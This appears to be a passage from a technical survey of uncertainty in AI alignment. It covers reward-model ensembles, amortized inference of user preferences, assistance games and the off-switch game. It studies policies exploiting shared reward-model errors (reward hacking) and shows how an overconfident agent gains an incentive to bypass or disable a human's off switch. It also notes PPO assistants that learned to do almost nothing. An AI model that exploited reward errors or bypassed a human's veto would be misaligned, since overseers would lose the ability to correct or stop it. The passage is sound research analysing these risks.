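| 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Separate pretraining always did better, although its advantage in reinforcement learning almost vanished at the largest size. At the smallest size, all three versions scored about −0.96 with the strongest penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started. With the weakest penalty, which allows the most optimization, the single model and the ensemble with shared pretraining both scored well below −0.96. The separately pretrained ensemble scored slightly above it, but it had scored −0.34 with an intermediate penalty, so too much optimization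 hurt it as well.

Averaging seems to have produced most of these gains. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean, which should steer the policy away from responses with uncertain scores. For the largest separately pretrained ensemble, this lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5%, and using the lowest member's score lowered it to 88.3%. Both methods helped slightly at the smallest size. These gains are therefore not good evidence that disagreement between members identified the wrong scores.

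The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, a language model not trained on those comparisons, also scored ensembles above single models. Its scores showed more cases than the first judge's in which further optimization made the outputs worse.

### Errors that survived separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that reinforcement learning exaggerated even with separately pretrained members:

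- The dialogue policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists.
- The summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

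In each case, training against the individual members produced the same habit, so averaging them couldn't remove it. The members had different pretraining seeds but shared the same architecture, source of pretraining text and comparisons. If people slightly prefer longer summaries within the range they see, each model can learn that longer is better, and no example shows it when a summary is too long. Optimization then leads the policy to write summaries beyond that range, where the models extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues identified these habits from changes in the outputs and didn't ask people to rate those outputs, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

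### What ten disagreeing reward models measure

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) conclude that independently trained reward models disagree substantially, which appears to contradict these earlier results. They used ten reward models trained on the same data to score responses in RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs an accepted response with a rejected one for each prompt. The variance of the ten scores for the same accepted response averaged above 4 in each of four categories.

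Their appendix shows that the ten models were much less independent than this suggests. They first trained one reward model, based on Gemma-2B, on the comparisons. They then froze its network, added nine more final layers beside the first, and trained only those ten layers. Because nothing else was trained after the freeze, the formula for a frozen network applies exactly, with 2,048 weights in each final layer. The spread across the ten models can show different ways of using the representation they share, but it can't show what that representation misses.

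Much of the spread also has no effect on preferences. The logistic model predicts people's choices from score differences alone, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and training leaves the constant undetermined. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a paper they have since revised, separate the two kinds of disagreement for a ten-member ensemble built in the same way:

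| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the accepted response's score | Mean variance of accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the scores of the two responses varied independently and equally, the right-hand figure would be twice the left-hand one. For reasoning, it is about a fiftieth of the left-hand figure, so the members nearly agree on how much better the accepted answer is. For chat, they disagree about the difference as well, and Banerjee and colleagues are right that constants can't explain that. But the members of an ensemble can disagree widely and still share most of their mistakes, and r can't be determined from these figures alone because that requires a comparison with the truth.

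Eisenstein and colleagues have a simple fix for the constants. They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every ensemble member towards the same zero point.

### Penalties and weights based on the spread

The most common way to make training cautious is to subtract a multiple of the variance from each score. Banerjee and colleagues instead divide by the variance:

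adjusted score = (R − c)/σ²

R is the mean of the ensemble members' scores for a response, and σ² is the variance of those scores. The constant c is the average of R over the responses to the same prompt, weighted by 1/σ².

For example, suppose three responses have mean scores of 3, 2 and 1 and variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of the variance gives 2.6, 1.95 and 0.95, so the first response still ranks highest despite its high variance. Subtracting the inverse-variance-weighted mean of the scores (about 1.59) and then dividing by each variance gives about 0.35, 0.82 and −1.18, so the second response ranks highest.

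In the 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 with a related method that multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance. They scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, 29% of policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 5% with the related method. The mean scores did not differ significantly. Variances above 4 also make the penalty several times stronger overall, which may itself account for part of the improvement.

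The revised paper makes a better comparison, because it sets the same limit on how far the policy can move for every method. The ensemble had 20 final layers on one Llama-3.2-1B network, trained in full. At the loosest limit, the chance of ending up below the starting policy was:

| Policy | Ordinary training | Subtract a tenth of the variance | Divide by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 38% | 37% | 25% |
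| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 62% | 5% |

So the spread of an ensemble built from one pretrained model can be informative. But at the tightest limit, the three methods were nearly equal on Pythia, at 15 to 16%. The judge was again a reward model, so any mistakes it shared with the ensemble would not count against a policy.

Dividing by the variance also works under some kinds of collapse. If r were 0.9 for every response, the spread would be too small by the same factor everywhere. Every adjusted score would grow by that factor, and the policy would still move in the right direction. But an agent that used the same spread to calculate the value of asking would stop asking far too early, because that value depends on the absolute size of the uncertainty, not just on how it compares between responses.

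Weighting rewards by the ensemble's spread is dangerous when the members' errors are more correlated on some responses than on others. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their weighting minimizes the chance of doing worse than the starting policy, provided that the policy moves only a little and the variance of the total error is known. An ensemble can estimate only the variance of the error that its members don't share. If all the members overrate lists by a similar amount, their scores for lists have a low spread, and dividing by that spread gives the inflated scores extra weight.

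### Newer attempts to keep members apart

Most recent methods still use one pretrained model and try to get more diversity from it. One option is an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to a common network. *POETS* (2026), which applies this idea to policies, warns that sharing a network risks a collapse in diversity and uses a separate learning rate for the adapters to counter this. In its best runs, disagreement peaked after about 5% of training and then slowly declined. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) also reports that diversity collapses during training, though its ensembles are not reward models. Disagreement should also decline when the evidence settles a question, so a decline alone does not show that an ensemble has become overconfident.

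One can also compute a Gaussian posterior over the final layer, usually with a Laplace approximation. This replaces the random final layers with a calculated covariance C, but the disagreement formula stays the same, and two responses with the same vector still get the same score as each other under every hypothesis. A posterior over an adapter is more flexible because changing the adapter also changes the vectors, but it still covers only models close to the one that was trained.

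*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ensemble and Bayesian methods for reward models on the same measures. A model's score rises when it is confident and right about a human comparison and falls when it is confident and wrong. The base model's size and starting point mattered most, and *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. Ensemble members that start this way share even more training. The benchmark would penalize the resulting shared errors if they appeared in its comparisons, but not if they appeared only in responses a policy later learns to write.

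In its ensembles of small networks on top of a language model, *RewardUQ* penalizes each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, which should keep the members different from one another. It also penalizes the squared sum of scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues do. This second penalty is important because *RewardUQ* counts a model as confident only if the score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. On RewardBench's reasoning prompts, undetermined constants in the members' scores could make the ranges overlap even though the members almost agree on the difference between the two responses' scores.

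The best evidence on how shared training affects diversity comes from ordinary language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable error in predicting the next token into the part that averaging across models removes and the part that remains. Disagreement between models can reveal only the first part. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the second shrinks faster. According to the paper's fitted curves for pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size cuts the first part by about 24% and the second by about 47%. Disagreement should therefore be a better guide to error in ensembles of larger models, at least when the members are trained largely separately.

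Ensemble members that separate late in training do not get the full benefit of ensembling. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained several models from one partly trained model, the models' disagreement fell predictably as the shared portion of training grew. They conclude that adapter ensembles and posteriors fitted around a single trained model face the same limit. They did not test reward models, which can also share errors because they are trained on the same human comparisons.

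It is still unclear whether pretraining reward models separately would improve the choice of questions. Gleave and Irving proposed the idea, but Eisenstein and colleagues tested separate pretraining only for optimization, with models that are small by current standards. Using ensembles to choose questions did help in Zhou and Biyik's work, but on control tasks, where the members shared no pretrained language model.

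Choosing questions well also matters for optimization, because a good question could correct an error before the policy exploits it. If every ensemble member overrates lists, a rule based on disagreement gives no reason to ask about them, even after they make up half of the policy's answers. A random sample of 20 of the policy's answers would then include about ten lists for people to judge.

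## Networks trained to guess what a user wants

An ensemble produces several estimates of the objective, and the agent uses the differences among them to measure its uncertainty. Amortized inference instead trains one network in advance to output the agent's whole belief about the objective. But training minimizes the average error over many simulated users, so the belief can be badly wrong for an unusual user even if it is good for typical ones.

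### Learning a posterior from simulated principals

To train such a network, a designer needs a prior and a response model but doesn't have to compute a posterior. In the example with the slow train and the fast flight, the designer could simulate 1,000 principals. About 400 would be thrifty, of whom about 320 would choose the train, and about 600 would be hurried, of whom about 120 would choose it. For each principal, the network receives the choice and outputs a probability for each objective. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true objective. Of the 440 principals who chose the train, 320 were thrifty, so the average penalty is lowest if the network gives thrift a probability of 0.73 when the choice is the train. This is the exact posterior, which the network can learn without applying Bayes' rule.

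In general, the average penalty equals

E[KL(p(θ | x), q(θ | x))] + a constant

where x is the evidence, θ the objective, p the exact posterior and q the network's output, and E averages over the simulated evidence. This is the mass-covering direction of the divergence, so a network trained in this way has no built-in tendency to drop one of two peaks. Not all amortized methods have this advantage. Chan and van der Schaar's network minimizes the reverse divergence, so it can be mode-seeking as well.

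Even with the mass-covering penalty, the network's output matches the exact posterior only if the network is flexible enough and the designer simulates enough principals. With too few simulated principals, the network can memorize the training cases and then give confident but wrong answers about new ones.

### The output family and the network

A network's belief can be wrong because no distribution it can output fits the exact posterior, or because it outputs the wrong one of those available. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates the two errors as follows:

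KL(q, p) = KL(q*, p) + [KL(q, p) − KL(q*, p)]

Here q* is the distribution in the output family closest to the exact posterior for this particular principal. The first term is the approximation gap, and the bracketed expression is the amortization gap.

In the desk example, the best single Gaussian covered the peak at +1 and had a divergence of 0.36. If a network instead output the narrow Gaussian at −4, the divergence would be 1.20, made up of an approximation gap of 0.36 and an amortization gap of 0.84. As before, the Gaussian at −4 leads to the better decision despite its higher divergence.

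Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in image models, where the network infers a compressed code for each picture. On handwritten digits, each gap made up nearly half of the total. The amortization gap was larger than the other gap on pictures of clothing, and much larger on colour photographs. A bigger network reduced the total, mainly by reducing the amortization gap.

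*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the network instead, because one that is too flexible generalizes worse. Both findings can hold, since a larger network can fit its training cases better and still do worse on new ones. The sizes of the gaps in image models are weak evidence about beliefs over objectives, but they show that a richer output family may leave most of the error in place.

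The tutorial describes how to remedy the amortization gap by treating the network's output as a first guess and then optimizing it for the individual case. For an assistant, this would mean some extra computation for each user.

### Unusual principals and long histories

Suppose one principal in 1,000 wants something unusual, and the network's belief about that person has a divergence of 3 from the exact posterior. Correcting that belief completely would lower the average penalty by only 0.003. Reducing the divergence by 0.01 for each of the other 999 would lower it by more than three times as much, so training puts little pressure on the network to improve its belief about the unusual principal.

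The exact posterior also gives unusual wishes a low probability at first, but it can change quickly. For the traveller who wanted low emissions, the probability of that objective rose from 5% to 85% after two choices. A network that had seen few such travellers in training might not raise the probability as much. If the simulator had produced none, the network would have learned to give that objective almost no probability, and the effect would be much the same as if the objective were missing from a list of particles.

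Long histories are hard for two reasons. First, twenty yes-or-no answers can form over a million different histories, so most of those the network receives in use will not have appeared in training. Second, a long history requires more precision. Suppose a preference has a standard normal prior and each answer reveals it with a noise variance of 1. After n answers, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). The table shows what happens if the network gets this standard deviation right but its mean is always off by 0.1.

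| Answers so far | Exact standard deviation | Error in the mean, in standard deviations | True value falls in the network's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 89% of the time |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1 | 74% of the time |

An error that was harmless after three answers makes the network clearly overconfident after 99.

Some networks also leave out part of the history. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists networks from earlier work that infer each hidden value from only part of a sequence. If an assistant's network left out the one choice that revealed an unusual wish, its belief about what the user wants would shift back towards what the average user wants.

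### Testing whether a learned belief is too narrow

A designer can use simulation to check whether a network's beliefs are too narrow or too wide, without knowing the exact posterior. In a coverage test, the designer draws an objective from the prior, simulates the principal's behaviour and has the network output a region to which it assigns 90% probability. Over many simulated principals, these regions should contain the true objective 90% of the time.

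Simulation-based calibration uses ranks instead. For each simulated principal, the designer draws, say, nine values from the network's belief and counts how many fall below the true value. If the belief is exact, the true value is like a tenth draw from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. If the belief is too narrow, the true value falls below or above all nine draws too often. The table gives the results for a belief with the right mean and a bell-shaped posterior.

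| Network's standard deviation | True value in the 90% interval | True value below all nine draws | True value above all nine draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the exact one | 59% | 24% | 24% |
| Exact | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice the exact one | 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

With 1,000 simulated principals, the standard error of a 90% coverage rate is about one percentage point, so neither error would be hard to detect.

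*A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans et al., 2022) reports coverage tests on several kinds of methods that learn posteriors from scientific simulators. All of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Combining several trained networks made the posteriors more reliable.

But a network can pass these tests and still be useless. One that ignored the evidence and always output the prior would pass perfectly, because the designer draws the true objectives from that same prior. The tests also average over principals. If 5% of principals were unusual and the network's 90% region covered their objectives only half the time, 92% coverage for everyone else would bring the average back to 90%. The designer would have to test unusual principals and long histories separately. Even then, the tests compare the network only with its own simulator, so they can't show whether real people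 behave like the simulated ones.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, checked the stated confidence of four language-model agents during tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the checks hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. Stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

They also point out that good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration over the whole task. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps and is right about each 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is about 60% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. These results concern whether the agent will succeed, not whether it knows what the user wants.

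### An assistant that predicts a house block by block

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied learned goal inference to an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Together they gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

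The assistant's network receives the history of the game and has four outputs: a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a belief about the goal. The belief is a separate probability distribution over ten block types (including air) for each location in the grid. Training uses the logarithmic penalty, so a perfectly trained network would output the correct probabilities for each location.

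But even perfect probabilities for each location leave out how the locations depend on one another. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the person wants a ten-block wall, so building it would be worth +10 if they do and −10 if they don't. If the assistant treats the blocks as ten independent guesses, it expects the gains and losses to mostly cancel. A truthful answer about whether to build would be worth 5 under the exact belief but only 1.2 under the independent one. So a belief could pass a calibration test for every block and still make a question about the wall look much less valuable than it is.

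AssistanceZero can avoid some of this error through planning. It simulates possible futures, and after each simulated action by the person, the network computes a new belief from the longer history. If the network has learned that one block of a wall is usually followed by the rest, the planner can account for the fact that the person's next move will show whether they want all ten blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal predictor also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, a problem typical of amortized inference, so they added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, though the error ranges overlap. An assistant with no memory of the history contributed nothing.

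They compared the full system with two simpler assistants. One worked like code autocompletion, learning to predict what a person would do next and acting when it was confident. The other started from the same model and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with a simulated person and the ratings from a study in which 16 people built with three of the assistants.

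| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocompletion | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The assistant couldn't ask questions, but it could wait and watch. In one case it let the person outline the foundation before digging it out. In another it built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. People in the study were impressed by how well it learned from corrections. Acting first and correcting later is reasonable in this game, where a wrong block loses one point and is easy to remove, but it would be a much worse policy for deleting files.

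Laidlaw and colleagues report no calibration measure for the goal predictions, so the assistant's success doesn't show that its beliefs had the right amount of uncertainty. Calibration would be simple to check, because the true block at every location of a test house is known. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that Laidlaw and colleagues' method performs well in practice, but that designing learning algorithms that provably play such games optimally is still an open problem.

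The same experiments show that an assistant can look cautious for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a separate planner. These assistants learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal, in which the clearest early pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually loses points. The best PPO assistant, which had a modified reward and an extra training signal for correct blocks, built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% with the same simulated person.

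Conversely, an assistant can seem surer than it is to an observer who infers its beliefs from its actions. The researchers ran the autocompletion assistant at a sampling temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates the differences between its probabilities. At that setting, an assistant that gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40% takes the first 79% of the time.

Assistants did worst when they trained with simulated people who acted almost optimally, and such models of people also predicted real people's behavior poorly. This error comes from the response model rather than the approximation.

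### Language models compared with an exact Bayesian assistant

A language model can also act as an amortized inference network, since it reads a conversation and responds as if it had some belief about the user. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared several models with exact inference on a problem small enough to solve.

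In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. Each user always picks the flight with the highest reward.

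The exact assistant starts by giving all 624 possible users equal probability. After each choice the user makes, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that is best under the average of the remaining preferences. Qiu and colleagues tested every assistant after each round on 100 new sets of flights, without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

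| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models improved little after the first round, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds did not help Gemma 2 9B. All these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to models trained to reason at length.

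Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident, because a model with far too wide a belief would also recommend the wrong flights. But in one example that Qiu and colleagues examined in detail, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that contradicted the choices it had already seen. Its final accuracy also fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's preferences and the model's initial expectations, while the exact assistant showed almost no such effect. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option.

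This kind of error can go unnoticed with real users because many people want cheap flights. When 500 people chose flights according to their own preferences, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. An assistant could therefore do well in a test on typical users while learning almost nothing about each individual.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models in two ways. In one, the models learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, they learned to imitate the exact assistant, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds.

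| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These accuracies were measured after round five. Imitating the exact assistant's guesses may work better than training on the right answers because the guesses depend only on the evidence so far. Two users with the same history can want different flights next, so the right answers are a noisier signal. Wrong answers alone don't explain the gain, since training Gemma on right answers with 40% random errors raised its accuracy only to 45%. The benefit carried over to other tasks. Bayesian teaching raised the models' accuracy on hotel recommendations, which they had not trained on, from 36–41% to 59–66%.

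A learned approximation can beat an exact posterior whose model of how users choose is wrong. The exact assistant assumes that users always choose according to their preferences, so a single slip permanently rules out the true preferences. If users slip 20% of the time, the true preferences remain possible after all five rounds only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. When simulated users slipped between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma with Bayesian teaching did better than the exact assistant it had learned from.

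### Why an agent assumes instead of asking

The language models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments had to recommend a flight in every round, so the results concern how models learn from choices, not whether they ask the user questions. When an agent can ask but doesn't, as in the phone tasks, researchers can only infer its belief about the user from its actions or its answers to their questions.

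There is some evidence that models ask too little because their beliefs about the user are poor. A model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest flight, and barely revises that assumption when the user picks a more expensive one, has little reason to ask about price. The late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found also supports this explanation, since an agent too sure it is on the right track will see no need to check.

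Laidlaw and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages clarifying questions because people usually rate a single response, and a question leaves the task unfinished. An agent trained this way might answer at once even when it is unsure what the user wants. The researchers did not test this argument. Some agents cannot ask at all. An autocompletion assistant, such as the version of GitHub Copilot they discuss, can only guess when a coding task is ambiguous.

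The phone-task results of Ning and colleagues fit both explanations. The agents did better with an explicit clarification phase, which suggests that habit or training had kept them from asking. But they also asked more needless questions, which suggests that they could not tell well which details they were missing. The household tasks of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise show that fine-tuning a model to ask can make it ask more without making it ask about the right things.

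A model can also estimate a user's preferences usefully and then fail to use that estimate in its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. For Gemma 2 9B, the calculated choices were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the flights it recommended directly. Across the untrained models, the two methods picked the same flight only 21 to 53% of the time. Giving Gemma the exact assistant's posterior in words did not fix this, as its direct recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

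One could test these explanations by asking an agent for its probabilities and using them to compute the value of a question. In the example of the non-refundable ticket, asking has a net value of 3.5 if the agent puts the chance that the user wants the ticket at 70%. If the agent buys without asking, it is acting against its stated belief, and its training is a likelier cause than overconfidence. If it puts the chance at 98%, asking has a net value of −0.7, so buying at once is consistent with its belief, and one would need to check whether that belief is justified. The test is uncertain, however, because an agent may not act on the probabilities it states. Qiu and colleagues found a mismatch between models' stated ratings and their recommendations. After Bayesian teaching, the ratings and recommendations agreed 81% of the time for Gemma and Llama but only 35% for Qwen, so the test would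 be more convincing for some models than for others.

A model can also be trained directly to decide when to ask. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) do this in *To Ask or Not to Ask* for classification tasks in which a human expert has information that the machine lacks. They train one model on the machine's own data and another that also uses the expert's input. If the machine may consult the expert in at most 10% of cases, the best rule is to ask in the 10% where the expert's input is expected to reduce the error most, skipping any where it isn't expected to reduce the error.

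In one example, the right label depends on one fact that only the machine knows and another that only the expert knows. Either alone is right half the time, so handing the decision to the expert doesn't improve accuracy, but asking the expert for the missing fact lets the machine choose the right label every time. An assistant is often in this position, for example when it knows which flights are available and the user knows what matters to them.

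If a machine can ask only a fixed number of questions, underestimating the gain from each one by the same factor does no harm, because only their ranking matters. But if it wrongly expects to gain nothing from asking unusual users, it will put all its questions to other users.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose changing the incentive instead, by training a language model on simulated users with hidden tasks and rewarding it for completing the task by the end of the conversation. For a coding assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests that its program must pass. They expect such a model to ask clarifying questions when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. An experiment could train one copy of a model with this reward and another with ratings of single responses, then compare their questions and stated beliefs. This would show how much of the failure to ask questions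 comes from the incentive.

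## The off-switch game played with four kinds of posterior

An agent that never asks a question can still let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to work out when an agent has a reason to allow this. If the person never makes mistakes, a belief that is too narrow only weakens that reason, but it can give the agent a reason to bypass a person who sometimes does.

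### The game

The agent has one action in mind, worth U to the human it works for. The human knows U, and the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once.** This bypasses the human and yields U.
- **Propose the action and wait.** The human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.
- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.

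Bypassing the human could mean disabling the switch or acting before anyone can object. The agent aims only to maximize the human's utility, so the two have no conflict of interest. They can disagree only because they know different things or because the human makes a mistake.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

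Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent waits if Δ is positive. Δ can be positive only if the human's decision depends on U, because waiting helps only when a veto is evidence that the action is bad. If the agent were stopped on a coin flip instead, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

### A human who never errs

A human who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Δ is the value of asking, before subtracting any drawbacks of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that Δ is never negative with such a human, and that it is strictly positive if the agent thinks U could be positive or negative. When the mean of U is positive, Δ equals the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is.

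Suppose the agent's belief is a bell curve with a mean of 1. If its standard deviation is 1, the Gaussian formula from the desk example gives waiting a value of 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. Acting at once is worth 1, so Δ is 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.977 + 0.027 = 1.004. The last column of the table subtracts 0.01 for the interruption.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to wait | After the interruption |
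|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.010 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 divides the incentive to wait by about 20, because normal distributions have thin tails. An agent with a standard deviation below about 0.58 does not wait. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent's approximation halves it, the agent acts immediately and loses 0.073 in expectation.

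The incentive depends only on the absolute value of the mean. With a mean of −1, the same approximation would make the agent switch itself off when it should have proposed the action. This is safe, but the human loses the benefit of actions she would have allowed.

### A human who sometimes errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure it should drive there safely, and a toddler is a poor judge of whether it is, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

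To allow for mistakes, let π(U) rise gradually with U instead of jumping from 0 to 1. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a standard identity gives

E[π(U) · U] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow the action if its value rises slightly. The next step is to subtract max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, this leaves σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human stops the agent. If μ is negative, it leaves σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the probability that she allows an action the agent expected to be bad. Either way, the human has overruled the agent's best guess, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction. Their Theorem 2 combines the two cases:

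Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The subtracted term is the loss the agent would expect if corrections came at random. The other term is the gain from corrections depending on U. This gain equals the variance of the agent's belief times the human's average responsiveness, so halving the standard deviation divides the gain by four unless her average responsiveness also changes.

Suppose the human perceives U with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 and allows the action if it looks positive to her. Then π(U) = Φ(U). With s = √(σ² + 1), her average responsiveness is φ(μ/s)/s and the probability of a correction is Φ(−|μ|/s). In the table, μ = 1 and waiting carries no penalty.

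| Agent's standard deviation | σ² × responsiveness | Mean × P(correction) | Incentive to wait | Agent's estimate of U after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 0.161 = 0.646 | 0.327 | +0.318 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 1 × 0.220 = 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.239 = 0.060 | 0.186 | −0.126 | +0.68 |

The last column shows why the sign changes. An agent with a standard deviation of 2 would take a veto as good evidence that the action is harmful. An agent with a standard deviation of 1 would attribute the veto mostly to human error and still think the action slightly worthwhile. Because it expects to disagree with her veto, it estimates that it does better by bypassing her. The incentive changes sign at a standard deviation of about 1.07. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 2, an agent that halves it loses 0.318.

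At the extreme, an agent with no uncertainty loses |U| by waiting if the human decides wrongly and gains nothing if she decides correctly. It therefore waits only if she never errs, and even then it is indifferent between waiting and making its own choice.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the case for deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. If waiting is free, overconfidence alone can reduce the agent's incentive to defer to zero, but the agent has a positive reason to bypass the human only if she also makes mistakes.

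### Beliefs that are not bell curves

Theorem 2 assumes a bell curve, which excludes beliefs with several peaks or a long tail. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this restriction. For any belief and any pattern of human error, they show that the value of waiting is

P(U > 0) · r₊ · E[U | U > 0] + P(U < 0) · (1 − r₋) · E[U | U < 0]

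Here r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the human decides correctly when the action is good and when it is bad, respectively. (The printed theorem has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has the right term.) The agent needs only these two probabilities, the chance that U is positive, and the average gain and loss to choose among its three options.

In the desk-clearing example, clearing the desk is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, so clearing it without asking has an expected value of −0.5. If the owner decides wrongly 10% of the time, the formula gives waiting a value of 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.51. A robot with the exact posterior therefore proposes to clear the desk and waits. A robot that kept only the peak at +1 bypasses the owner, because it values waiting at 0.9 and clearing the desk at 1.

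An approximation with the right mean and variance can also misstate the agent's incentive to defer. Each belief in the table has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the human never errs.

| Belief about U | Chance of harm | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 0% | 0 |
| Bell curve | 16% | 0.083 |
| −2 with probability 0.1, otherwise 1.33 | 10% | 0.200 |

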